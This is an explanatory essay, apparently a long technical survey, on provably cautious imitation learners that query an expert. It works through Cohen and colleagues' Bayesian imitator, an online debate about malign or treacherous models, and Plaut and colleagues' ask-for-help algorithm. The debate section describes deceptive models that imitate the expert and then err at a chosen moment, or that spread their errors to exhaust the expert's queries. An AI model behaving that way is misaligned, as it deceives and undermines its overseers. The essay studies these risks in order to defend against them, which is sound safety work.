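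The number of queries roughly matches a simple calculation. A rival leaves the top set once its weight falls to about $10^{-14}$ of the leader's, which takes between 46 and 47 halvings. When the true probability is 1/3 and the rival's is 2/3, each answer halves or doubles the rival's relative weight, and on average reduces it by a third of a halving. The learner therefore needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. It needs so few because the models differ sharply and every answer helps tell them apart. Identifying the expert would take much longer if the candidate models differed only in rare situations.

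Twenty runs without a loss are encouraging, but rare failures are still possible, because the runs only rule out a loss rate above about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The simulated consultant is also guaranteed to be in the model class, is always available and never makes a mistake.

### The theorems with these numbers

The theorems apply directly to this example. The posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues report are consistent with equal prior weights, so $w(\pi_E) = 1/531{,}441$. The 17 actions are doing nothing and the 16 combinations of features.

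| Quantity | What the theorem gives | What the simulations found |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the truth ever leaves the top set | at most $5.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | not reported |
| Sum of the cubed query probabilities | at most $2.2 \times 10^{50}$ | cannot exceed 32,768, the number of steps |
| Chance of an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the expert | at most $8 \times 10^{52}$ | no client lost in 20 runs |

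The first bound is excellent, but the other two are numerically useless. Each query probability is at most 1, so the cubes can't add up to more than 32,768 even if the learner asks at every step. No probability can exceed 1 either, so a bound of $10^{52}$ adds nothing. The last bound is informative only if the expert's probability is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$, a decimal that begins with some 27 quintillion zeros. The fifth theorem therefore gives the agency's owner no assurance about any ordinary rare event.

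The cubic dependence on $1/\alpha$ contributes most to the size of the query bound. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w(\pi_E)$, the bound grows at least with the fourth power of $1/w(\pi_E)$, as Cohen and colleagues point out. They suggest reducing the problem by having the expert act alone at first and then using the resulting weights as the new prior. One observation nearly doubles the true model's weight when half the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, but hardly changes it when the models almost always agree.

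Suppose this works well and gives the consultant's true policy a weight of one half. If the agency accepts a 1 per cent chance of losing that policy, it can set $\alpha = 0.005$, and $K$ falls from $2.2 \times 10^{50}$ to about 8 billion, but the bound is still above the number of steps.

### What such loose bounds still establish

The theorems show that such an imitator is possible. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had previously shown that a learner could converge to an expert in a general environment without restarts. The bounds are finite and don't depend on the environment, so no environment can make the learner keep asking at a constant rate forever.

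The guarantee is also strong in practice for events that are impossible under the expert. If the true policy is in the top set and gives an action zero probability, the lowest probability in the set for that action is also zero. The learner then can't take that action on its own, and when it asks the expert, the expert doesn't take it either. The chance that such an event ever happens, over a run of any length, is therefore at most $\alpha/w(\pi_E)$, which doesn't include the enormous constant $K$. At the travel agency, the chance that a client who insists on a Michelin star ever gets a restaurant without one is at most about five in a billion.

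The loading platform is a harder case. If the operator's policy gives exactly zero probability to every action that could lead over the edge, the same argument protects the robot. But if the floor is sometimes wet enough to skid on, the operator has a tiny chance of falling too, and even a one-in-a-billion chance leaves practically no useful bound on the robot's probability of falling. The argument needs exact zeros, so it never applies to the many machine-learning models that give every action some positive probability.

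A better bound on queries alone wouldn't close this gap. The travel-agency learner asked about 487 times, so its query probabilities added up to about 487 on average. For a run with that total, the product of the factors $1 + \theta_t$ is at least $10^{146}$. The product is this large partly because the proof is loose. When the learner is certain to ask, the expert chooses the action, so the action probabilities are exactly hers, but the proof still allows a factor of 2. A more careful argument might give a much tighter bound, which would be consistent with the learner's good performance in the simulation.

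### What the guarantees assume

The main assumption is realizability, which means that one of the models is the expert's true policy. In theory, designers can satisfy it with a very large class of models. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all computer programs that run in linear time, where each program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. But an expert whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long then has a prior weight of about $10^{-301}$, and $K$ exceeds $10^{1200}$. In practice, the class has to be much smaller, and none of its models will match a real expert exactly. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the learner would be safe if some model were close enough to the expert and also made bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it.

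Designers also need to set $\alpha$, preferably a few orders of magnitude below $w(\pi_E)$. This is difficult because they don't know which model is true, so they can't look up its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on estimating it. If $\alpha$ is too large, the learner may rule out the true model and then act confidently on the wrong ones. If it is too small, the expert has to answer more questions than necessary.

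Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of $\alpha$ in a safety filter that uses the same kind of top set. A simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and learned from its rewards how good each option was. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an "explosion" ended the run. The filter blocked an option if any model in the top set gave it too high a chance of causing an explosion. With $\alpha$ near 0, the filter blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler filter that averaged over all the models.

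That experiment had 1,024 equally likely models, so the guarantee is meaningful only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. At large values of $\alpha$, the filter usually underestimated the danger of an option that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. The experiment had no expert to ask, and the run ended if the filter blocked every option. With an expert, much of the burden of caution would be extra queries instead of lost reward.

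The last two theorems also assume that neither the environment's response nor the expert's policy depends on whether the learner or the expert chose each action. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness. It fails if warehouse staff walk closer to the robot when they know the operator is driving. It also fails if the operator gets out of practice because the robot rarely asks her, since her policy then depends on how often it has asked.

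Even if all these conditions hold, the imitator still has to compute the weights and find the top set. This is manageable for the travel agency because the weights can be calculated separately for each client and feature, but that doesn't work for most experts. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the weights alone. A small collection of trained models, like the one in EnsembleDAgger, is an obvious substitute. Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider it a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities.

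### Where the idea came from

The algorithm grew out of earlier work on reinforcement learning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) described a "pessimistic" reinforcement learner that applies the same caution to models of the world. It keeps the most plausible world-models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.95$ and weights of 0.692, 0.277 and 0.031, it would keep the first two. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of the models it kept, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

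Such a learner would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to an expert. At each step, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the expert, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the expert would earn if both models were right. It hands over control if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the learner earns at least as much as the expert, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

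Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For a given event, the probability that the learner ever causes it for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world-model. The number $c$ describes a second model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the ratio of the second model's prior weight to the true model's. The evidence can't separate the two models while the event hasn't happened, so the ratio stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the second model in the set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The learner then either chooses something else or asks the expert.

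The warehouse designers could use this to protect against a first fall without defining a fall. But with $w = 0.001$ and $c = 10^{-6}$, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires $1 - \beta$ to be no more than $10^{-11}$. The argument also applies to harmless events. A very pessimistic robot would be as unwilling to be the first to take a safe shortcut as to be the first to drive off the platform. Once the operator had taken the shortcut, though, the robot would have a precedent for it.

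Pessimism also doesn't make a reward-seeking learner behave like the expert. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the expert chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. For every value of $\beta$, the learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time. This increases its reward, but an observer watching for a biased coin would eventually report one, which would probably never happen with the expert. An event that is unlikely under the expert can therefore be certain under the pessimistic learner. The 2022 imitator gives up the extra reward to rule this out. It also has finite bounds, however loose, whereas Cohen and Hutter's results on reward and querying describe only the limit of an endless run.

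## How many questions the Bayesian imitator must ask

The bound on the Bayesian imitator's queries is far too large to show how often a real expert would have to answer. A better proof could lower the bound, but some of the queries may be unavoidable. Researchers debated how many in an online discussion that began in February 2021, when Michael Cohen (2021) announced the algorithm on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

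### Candidate models with goals of their own

Cohen's post claimed that the algorithm limits what a "mesa-optimizer" could accomplish inside an imitator. A mesa-optimizer is a model that a learning process selects for predicting well, but that works by searching for ways to achieve a goal. The inner alignment problem is to make sure this goal is the one the designers intended.

One of the robot's candidate models of the operator might be such a program. It could predict her actions correctly for months and then, when it suited its goal, predict that she would steer over the edge. The participants called these models malign or treacherous. Rohin Shah's example was a model that simulates an alien civilization. The aliens realise that they are in a simulation, predict well so that the learner keeps relying on them, and eventually give a false prediction to influence the world outside.

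The imitator can't identify a malign model from past data if the model hasn't yet made an error. But when the model does err, the imitator queries the demonstrator instead of acting on the error, as long as the true model is still in the top set.

Koen Holtman worked out what happens if $\alpha$ is too large. Suppose there are ten billion equally likely candidates and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$. The top set then holds only 10,000 models. If the malign models all imitate the expert perfectly until the same moment, nothing distinguishes the true model from them, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the set. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, all ten billion are in the set and the first error triggers a query. The drawback is that any of the ten billion models can now cause a query.

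### One wrong model per question

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with an example in which the learner has to ask an enormous number of questions. There are $N$ equally likely models of a deterministic expert and $N$ dangerous decisions. At each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, that model is the true one, and all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action. At every other decision, the model that disagrees is wrong.

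The table shows the example for four models of the operator and four narrow turns on the platform.

| Turn | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | left | left | left |
| 2 | left | right | left | left |
| 3 | left | left | right | left |
| 4 | left | left | left | right |

Suppose C is true, so that going left at turn 3 takes the robot over the edge. At turn 1 the robot asks and the operator goes left, which eliminates A. Her answer at turn 2 eliminates B. At turn 3 she goes right, which eliminates D and leaves only C. A robot that followed the majority without asking would have chosen correctly at the first two turns and fallen at the third.

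Most answers eliminate only one model, so the learner needs up to $N-1$ answers, or about $N/2$ on average if every model is equally likely to be true. Accepting some risk doesn't reduce this number much. If the robot follows the majority without asking at a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the turns, it has a 1 per cent chance of falling.

Since each model has a prior weight of $1/N$, the number of queries grows like one over the prior weight of the true model. Cohen agreed that his algorithm could not do better, and that his proven bound was worse. For 1,000 models, two actions and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, his bound is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, but 999 queries are enough.

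Learning theorists usually hope that the number of answers needed will grow logarithmically with the number of models, as in active learning, so that 1,000 models would require about ten. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds are typically of order $\log(1/w)$ for predictors that average over all their models, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth, and of order $1/w$ for predictors that rely on the single most probable model. The imitator resembles the second kind. The difference is enormous for complicated experts. Christiano considered models a trillion bits long. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, a logarithmic bound for such a model is about a trillion, while $1/w$ has some 300 billion digits.

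### Permitting less excess risk

Christiano also asked how the number of queries depends on the permitted risk. Suppose the designers want the probability of a catastrophe to be at most $(1+\eta)$ times what it would be under the expert. He thought the number of queries would have to grow at least as fast as $1/\eta$, so reducing the permitted excess risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take at least ten times as many queries.

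He was thinking of a scheme called HCH, in which an imitated person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to other imitated people, who delegate in turn. With $N$ imitated decisions, he thought $\eta$ might have to be as small as $1/N$. The factors multiply, so 1,000 decisions that each raise the risk by a factor of 1.01 raise it by a factor of about 21,000 in total, compared with about 2.7 if each raises it by a factor of 1.001.

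Cohen hadn't proved any bound of this form. He believed the algorithm could satisfy one, but doubted that the number of queries could grow more slowly than $1/\eta$. He was 75 per cent confident that the shortcomings of his closest existing result came from the proof and not the algorithm. His bound on the KL divergence couldn't give a bound of this form either, because more data never brings it close to zero.

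### Whether wrong models disappear quickly

Cohen thought Christiano's example was unrealistic because most wrong models are wrong often. He expected that at least half of the wrong models that start with more weight than the truth would fail on a typical early observation. While this continued, he expected the number of queries to grow only logarithmically. The travel-agency simulation fits his view, since about 487 questions were enough for half a million candidates, but none of those candidates was malign.

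Malign models could greatly increase the number of questions. Suppose there are a million equally likely candidates. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary wrong models, and nearly all the rest are malign models that each make only one error, each at a different decision. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining ordinary models, about 20 answers eliminate them all. Eliminating the malign models may then take almost 1,000 more answers.

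Cohen accepted that the fast phase might end this way, though he wasn't convinced it would. The number of queries would then depend on the weight of the malign models relative to the true one. He also expected many malign models to err at the same moments, because some moments offer far more influence over the world than others. Even if their goals led them to predict different false actions, one answer from the expert would eliminate them all. If the thousand malign models erred at only 50 different moments, 50 answers would be enough.

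Christiano replied that a competent malign model would avoid erring at the same time as many others, since the learner would probably notice the disagreement and ask. Cohen answered that if the true model is in the top set, a single error triggers a query at any moment, so a model gains no advantage by erring when fewer others do. Spreading the errors out would use up the expert's time, which might help other malign models later but not the model that erred.

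I think Cohen is right about safety here, but his argument doesn't establish how many queries the imitator must make. If no error can succeed, there is little basis for predicting when malign models would err, or whether they would err together. Christiano also pointed out that if designers are willing to ask only a billion questions and face a billion competent malign models, at least one model can do as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen's algorithm doesn't limit the number of questions, but any real expert has limited time. Cohen agreed that his argument needed formal analysis, and suspected that the result might just restate it in mathematical notation as "Assumption 2".

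Evan Hubinger suggested that malign models might all match the true model until it left the top set, and then all err at once. Cohen replied that this can't happen if $\alpha$ is low enough. Models that give the same probabilities as the true model gain no weight relative to it, so matching it doesn't push it out. If $\alpha$ is too high, as in Holtman's example, the true model may be missing from the top set from the start.

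### Kosoy's query bound

Vanessa Kosoy, who had used the same idea of asking under uncertainty in her work on reinforcement learning, proposed a different algorithm in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It needs far fewer queries if malign models have little total weight. In her sketch there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every model is deterministic. The designers know two numbers:

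- $\delta$, a lower bound on the prior weight of the true model. The learner discards every model with less weight than this.
- $\varepsilon$, an upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign models.

Let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of the models that fit all the expert's answers so far and predict action 0, and $p_1$ the same for action 1. At each step:

1. If $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if $p_1 = 0$, the learner takes action 0.
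2. If $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$, or if $p_0 = 0$, it takes action 1.
3. Otherwise, it asks the expert and discards the models that predicted the other action.

The margin $\varepsilon$ prevents malign models from determining which action leads. If action 0 leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead if every malign model were removed. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot acts without asking at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but asks at 0.502 and 0.498.

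The learner asks only when the two sides are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. While the total remaining weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each side therefore has about half of it, and the expert's answer removes one side. It takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ such answers to bring the total down to around $\varepsilon$. After that, each query still removes at least one model, because both sides have some weight. Every model weighs at least $\delta$, so there can be only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ more queries. The total is of order

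$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this gives about 17 queries (7 in the first phase and 10 in the second), rather than the 1,000 we might expect from $1/\delta$. A stricter count that allows for the margin at each halving gives at most 19.

Christiano's example still requires as many questions as before. All 999 wrong models in it are malign, so $\varepsilon = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon/\delta = 999$. Kosoy's bound shows that the number of questions is large because of $\varepsilon/\delta$, the ratio of malign weight to true weight, and that ordinary wrong models add only a logarithmic term.

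Kosoy's algorithm also relies on a safety assumption that Cohen's doesn't need, that a predictor is safe as long as none of the models it uses is malign. But the remaining models can outweigh the true one, and Kosoy had acknowledged, when discussing a similar assumption, that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a harmless model. For example, one harmless model might have a robot pass a pillar on the left and then turn right, while another has it pass on the right and then turn left. If the robot takes its first action from the first model and its second from the other, it passes on the left and then turns left, which could take it over an edge.

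Setting $\varepsilon$ too low is also dangerous. Suppose harmless models with a combined weight of 0.48 predict "right", and harmless models with a combined weight of 0.47 predict "left". Malign models with a combined weight of 0.05 also predict "left", bringing the total for "left" to 0.52. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot would go left without asking, even though most of the harmless models' weight was on "right".

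Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic experts. For experts who act partly at random, he expected a version with a bound of order $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, which is 100 in the example. His reason was that malign models could make small changes to probabilities, which are harder to detect. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy, because a sequence of probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as $1/t$ does. This can't happen in the deterministic case, where every probability is 0 or 1. The discussion contains no proof for the random case.

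### How much weight malign models have

Christiano gave a significant probability to $\varepsilon/\delta$ being $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) or more. This could happen if the shortest malign model were only 100 bits shorter than the intended one. For models a trillion bits long, he didn't find such a difference surprising.

Cohen's best guess was that the malign model would be longer. It has to compute what the expert would do and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the expert's behaviour should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole program. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, and a malign model might generate its model of the expert this way. If Cohen were right, designers could use the simplest model and wouldn't need to solve the inner alignment problem. Cohen accepted this.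 He expected the simplest model to be safe, but worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

In 2016, Christiano described how a malign model might be short. A brief program could define a simple universe in which intelligent beings develop. These beings might guess that someone uses programs like theirs for prediction, and broadcast an imitation of an important world, with a false prediction at a moment useful to them. Their motive would also help to explain why the data come from one particular place, whereas an ordinary model has to specify that place at some length. Kosoy eventually accepted that this could make malign models more probable. She proposed a prior that gives every model a generous allowance for describing where its data come from, so that malign models would gain nothing from a shorter description. Christiano had considered something similar, and worried that any remaining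 flaw in the prior would give malign models an advantage.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute Christiano's account in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The beings have to choose which world to imitate by sampling from some distribution over important worlds that they could exploit. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model that sampled from that distribution directly, without the beings, would be much simpler. They add that the beings also have to specify where in the chosen world the data come from, so the beings have no advantage there.

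A direct model 20 bits shorter than the malign one would have about a million times its weight. But their reply assumes that defining an important, exploitable world takes less information than describing beings who could work out the definition themselves. This is the same disagreement about short programs that generate longer ones, and no theorem or measurement in the paper resolves it.

### Keeping many models

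Even if $\varepsilon/\delta$ is small enough for the expert to answer the queries, the predictions may require too much computation. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run one model most of the time, and estimated that Kosoy's approach would multiply the computation for each prediction by about $\varepsilon/\delta$. Each prediction would take ten times as much computation in the example with 17 queries, and would be impossible with a ratio of $2^{100}$.

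Hubinger's main exchange with Cohen was about this gap between Bayesian theory and real training. He first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Shah explained that the Bayesian part represents the training process, which selects among models that could be malign. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the result, but still doubted that any practical training process would resemble the Bayesian one.

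Designers normally train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one network to reduce its errors. Hubinger argued that this method finds whichever accurate model is easiest to reach, whereas the guarantee depends on comparing many models, including the true one. Cohen replied that a learner intelligent enough to be dangerous would have to consider many hypotheses, including any that a person could think of. Hubinger thought that a simple search could produce such a learner even if the search itself did not consider those hypotheses, just as evolution produced human intelligence.

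Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points to approximate the top set. Hubinger expected the networks' behaviour to be highly correlated, and Vlad Mikulik warned of shared errors, a weakness EnsembleDAgger also has. Cohen conceded this and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

The 2025 paper argues that a malign part is unlikely to survive gradient descent in an imitator anyway. A network with such a part would also need a part that computes what a person would do. During training, the malign part would always let the other part's output through, which a constant could also do, so further training should tend to erode the malign part or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design, especially if the two parts share parameters. They report no experiments.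 If they are right, the danger from malign models would be small even without a top set, but the robot could still fall because of an ordinary mistake.

Kosoy also pointed out, and Cohen agreed, that the imitator's guarantee covers the predictions a malign model outputs, but not the physical side effects of running the model on a computer.

### Whether waiting is safe

Both algorithms assume that asking the expert can't make matters worse. Kosoy stated this assumption explicitly and said that people should question it. The warehouse robot can usually brake and wait, but a robot that balances on two wheels may fall over before the operator responds.

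Christiano was particularly concerned about many systems stopping at once. If fifty robots share one operator and a fire alarm creates a situation their models don't cover, all fifty may stop and ask for help together. They would then block the exits while she answers them one by one, even though each robot is following its algorithm correctly. Kosoy hoped to avoid this by starting with a single AI project that would research how to organise larger systems. That would postpone the problem of simultaneous queries, but even a single robot needs an expert who can answer before the delay causes harm.

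## Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

The Bayesian imitator decides when to ask for help by comparing models of the expert. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, revised in 2025, uses a simpler test based on distance. Their learner asks for help when the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the expert chose the action the learner is about to take.

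They prove that the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking for help both go to zero as the horizon grows. The proof assumes that the expert's answers carry over to similar situations and that the expert's policy comes from a reasonably simple set. The bounds weaken quickly as situations take more numbers to describe.

### Survival as the only goal

At each step $t$, the learner receives an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. For the warehouse robot, $n$ is about five, with two numbers for position and one each for heading, speed and load. The learner then either takes an action $a_t$ or queries the expert, whose policy $\pi_E$ is fixed and deterministic.

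The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, a_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet, and the learner tries only to maximise the product of the payoffs. A robot that keeps dropping crates but never risks going over the edge therefore gets a perfect score.

The learner never sees a payoff. After a turn, the robot can tell that it didn't fall, but not whether the chance of falling was one in a million or one in ten. It learns only from queries, which reveal the expert's action for the current input. The robot then carries out that action, so querying adds no regret.

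The revised paper defines regret with logarithms:

$$R_T = \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t, \pi_E(x_t)\big) - \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

This is stricter than subtracting one product from the other. Suppose the operator survives a long run with probability 0.001 and the robot with probability 0.000001. The robot is a thousand times less likely to survive, and $R_T$ is about 6.9, even though the difference between the two probabilities is less than 0.001.

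The paper also bounds additive regret, the sum of the gaps between the expert's payoffs and the learner's. If the expert never causes a catastrophe, the learner's chance of causing one is at most its additive regret, so the numerical examples below use the additive bound. The bound on $R_T$ is of the same order, divided by the expert's lowest payoff, which must be above zero.

Both definitions compare the expert and the learner on the inputs that the learner meets, not on separate runs. Suppose a careless turn takes the robot to a wet patch where even the operator would have a one-in-ten chance of falling. Her payoff there is 0.9, and the regret doesn't penalise the robot for having got there. The model therefore accounts for this danger only if the careless turn itself has a low payoff.

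### Borrowing an answer from a similar situation

The robot will practically never meet exactly the same position, heading, speed and load twice. If each answer from the operator applied only to the exact input she saw, the robot could never stop asking. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization: there is a number $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and at every step,

$$\big|\,\mu_t\big(x, \pi_E(x)\big) - \mu_t\big(x, \pi_E(x')\big)\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

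The left side contains two payoffs in situation $x$, one for the action the expert would choose there and one for the action she would choose in $x'$. The gap between them is at most $L$ times the distance between the situations. If $L$ is 0.2 per metre, using the expert's answer from a situation 10 centimetres away adds at most 0.02 to the chance of a catastrophe.

In the paper's example, if a doctor has said that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too.

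The expert doesn't have to choose the same action in both situations. Suppose the operator turns inwards when she is less than a metre from the edge and otherwise drives straight. Her answers change abruptly at one metre, but either action is fairly safe at 99 or 101 centimetres, so the assumption holds with a modest $L$. If she turned only in the last centimetre, driving straight could be safe in one position but fatal slightly closer to the edge, and $L$ would have to be very large. A cautious expert therefore makes local generalization easier to satisfy.

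If the expert always chooses the safest action, local generalization follows from the more familiar assumption that the payoff of each fixed action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Local generalization then holds with constant $2L$.

### More answers than the learner can ask for

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner's query rate goes to zero, its worst-case regret grows without limit. Even if the expert never causes a catastrophe, such a learner is almost certain to cause one on a long enough run. This holds even when the payoffs never change and the inputs are independent random points between 0 and 1.

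Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action has a payoff of 1 at the boundaries between sections and falls to a minimum of

$$1 - \frac{L}{2f}$$

in the middle of a section. The payoffs change gradually enough to satisfy local generalization. Because both actions are harmless at the boundaries, the right action in one section reveals nothing about the next.

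If a learner takes a million steps with $L = 1$ and makes 10,000 queries, it asks for help on 1 per cent of steps. If the steps are divided into 100,000 sections, at least 90,000 sections contain no query, and in those the learner can only guess. It is wrong about 450,000 times. Each error carries an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but together the errors reduce the learner's chance of survival to about 32 per cent.

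The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With too few sections, the learner can ask about each of them. With a million sections, each error does so little harm that a learner that was always wrong would still survive at least 61 per cent of the time. The paper uses the square root of (queries × steps), which gives 100,000 here. With the same formula, a learner that asks on 0.1 per cent of steps has about a 2 per cent chance of survival, and one that asks on 0.01 per cent has about a four in a million chance.

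No learner can avoid this, because the answers it lacks are independent coin tosses. The expert's policy could be any pattern, so a guarantee requires some limit on how complicated the expert can be.

### Measuring how complicated an expert can be

Learning theory has two standard measures of the complexity of a set of policies. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the set of rules of the form "turn inwards if the edge is closer than $c$" has VC dimension 1. For a single input, some rule turns and another goes straight on, but for two inputs, no rule turns at the farther one and goes straight on at the nearer one. In the proof above, every combination of correct actions is possible, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

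The Littlestone dimension of a set of policies is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent shows the learner an input, waits for its guess and then announces the right action. At least one policy in the set must agree with all the announced actions. For a set of a million policies, the dimension is at most about 20, because a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

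The turning rules above have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent can show an input in the middle of the range where $c$ might lie, declare the guess wrong, and repeat this in the remaining half. Some value of $c$ always fits the opponent's answers, so the game never ends.

This opponent has to aim at smaller and smaller intervals. Smoothed inputs prevent that because the opponent can choose only the probability distribution an input is drawn from, and that distribution cannot be too concentrated. For some number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, the probability of an input landing in any region is at most $1/\sigma$ times what it would be under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an input has at most a 10 per cent chance of landing in a strip that covers 1 per cent of the platform.

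Plaut and colleagues' positive result holds when the expert's policy belongs to a set with finite Littlestone dimension, even if the inputs are arbitrary, or to a set with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. Ordinary online learning, where no single mistake does much harm, is also possible under these conditions. They conclude that any set of policies that is learnable when mistakes can't be catastrophic is also learnable when they can be, provided that the learner can ask for help and local generalization holds.

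Whether a finite VC dimension is enough for arbitrary inputs remains open. It is enough for at least some sets, including the turning rules, for which the paper gives a separate algorithm.

### The algorithm

The learner predicts the expert's actions with Hedge, a standard method that Freund and Schapire published in 1997, and also checks how familiar each situation is. Hedge keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list and lowers the weights of policies that predict badly.

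The set of possible expert policies may be infinite, so the designers first replace it with a finite list of candidates. In the smoothed case, the list has to contain a close match for every policy in the set, one that differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the input space. They also have to fix the horizon $T$ in advance. For two actions, each step then works like this:

1. With probability $p = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, the learner queries the expert and carries out her action. It multiplies the weight of each candidate that predicted a different action by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small number.
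2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and finds the action this candidate proposes.
3. It looks through its record of past answers for the nearest input at which the expert chose the proposed action. If that input is more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away, or there isn't one, the learner queries the expert, carries out her action and adds it to the record.
4. If the recorded input is close enough, the learner takes the proposed action by itself.

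Suppose the robot's only input is its distance from the edge, and the limit in step 3 is 10 centimetres. The operator has answered twice so far, turning inwards at 0.80 metres and going straight on at 1.60 metres. At 1.65 metres, the chosen candidate proposes going straight on. The operator gave the same answer 5 centimetres away, which is within the limit, so the robot acts.

At 0.85 metres, the candidate again proposes going straight. The nearest recorded input is 5 centimetres away, but the operator turned there. The nearest place where she went straight is 75 centimetres away, so the robot asks the operator for help. A detector that flagged only unfamiliar places would have let the robot continue towards the edge.

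Only the random queries change the weights. They sample each kind of situation in proportion to how often it occurs, so a candidate's errors on them reflect its errors overall. Updating on the queries in step 3 as well would give too much importance to unusual situations. With $p = 0.1$, a typical value of $\eta$ is about 0.007, so one wrong prediction reduces a candidate's weight by less than 1 per cent, and about 100 halve it. The weights must change this slowly because even the best candidate may only approximate the expert, and will sometimes be wrong.

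For more than two actions, the designers can run one copy of the algorithm per action, with each copy learning whether the expert would choose its action. This multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of actions. In their later paper, which adds reward, Plaut and colleagues generalise the proof so that other suitable online learners can replace Hedge.

### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

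Hedge limits how often the learner's proposed action differs from the expert's. Russo and colleagues showed in 2024 that if Hedge gets feedback with probability $p$ at each step, it makes at most $\log(\text{number of candidates})/p^2$ more mistakes than the best candidate. Since $p^2 = 1/(\varepsilon T)$, this bound equals $\varepsilon T$ times the logarithm. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more random queries and fewer mistakes.

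The familiarity check limits how much each mistake can raise the chance of catastrophe. When the learner acts by itself, it takes an action that the expert chose at some input within $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ of the current one. By local generalization, this raises the chance of catastrophe by at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. This bound holds at every step, however bad Hedge's candidates are.

Multiplying the number of mistakes by the cost of each gives a total regret of order

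$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\;T\,\varepsilon^{1+1/n}\,\log(T + 1/\varepsilon),$$

where $d$ is the VC or Littlestone dimension. In the Littlestone case, $\sigma$ plays no part and can be set to 1.

The learner may still make hundreds of mistakes, but the check limits the harm from each one by keeping it close to something the expert has done. DAgger's gates did not limit the harm a single mistake could do.

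The number of queries has three parts, of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{\varepsilon}} \;+\; \frac{d}{\sigma}\,T\varepsilon\log(T+1/\varepsilon) \;+\; \frac{D^n}{\varepsilon},$$

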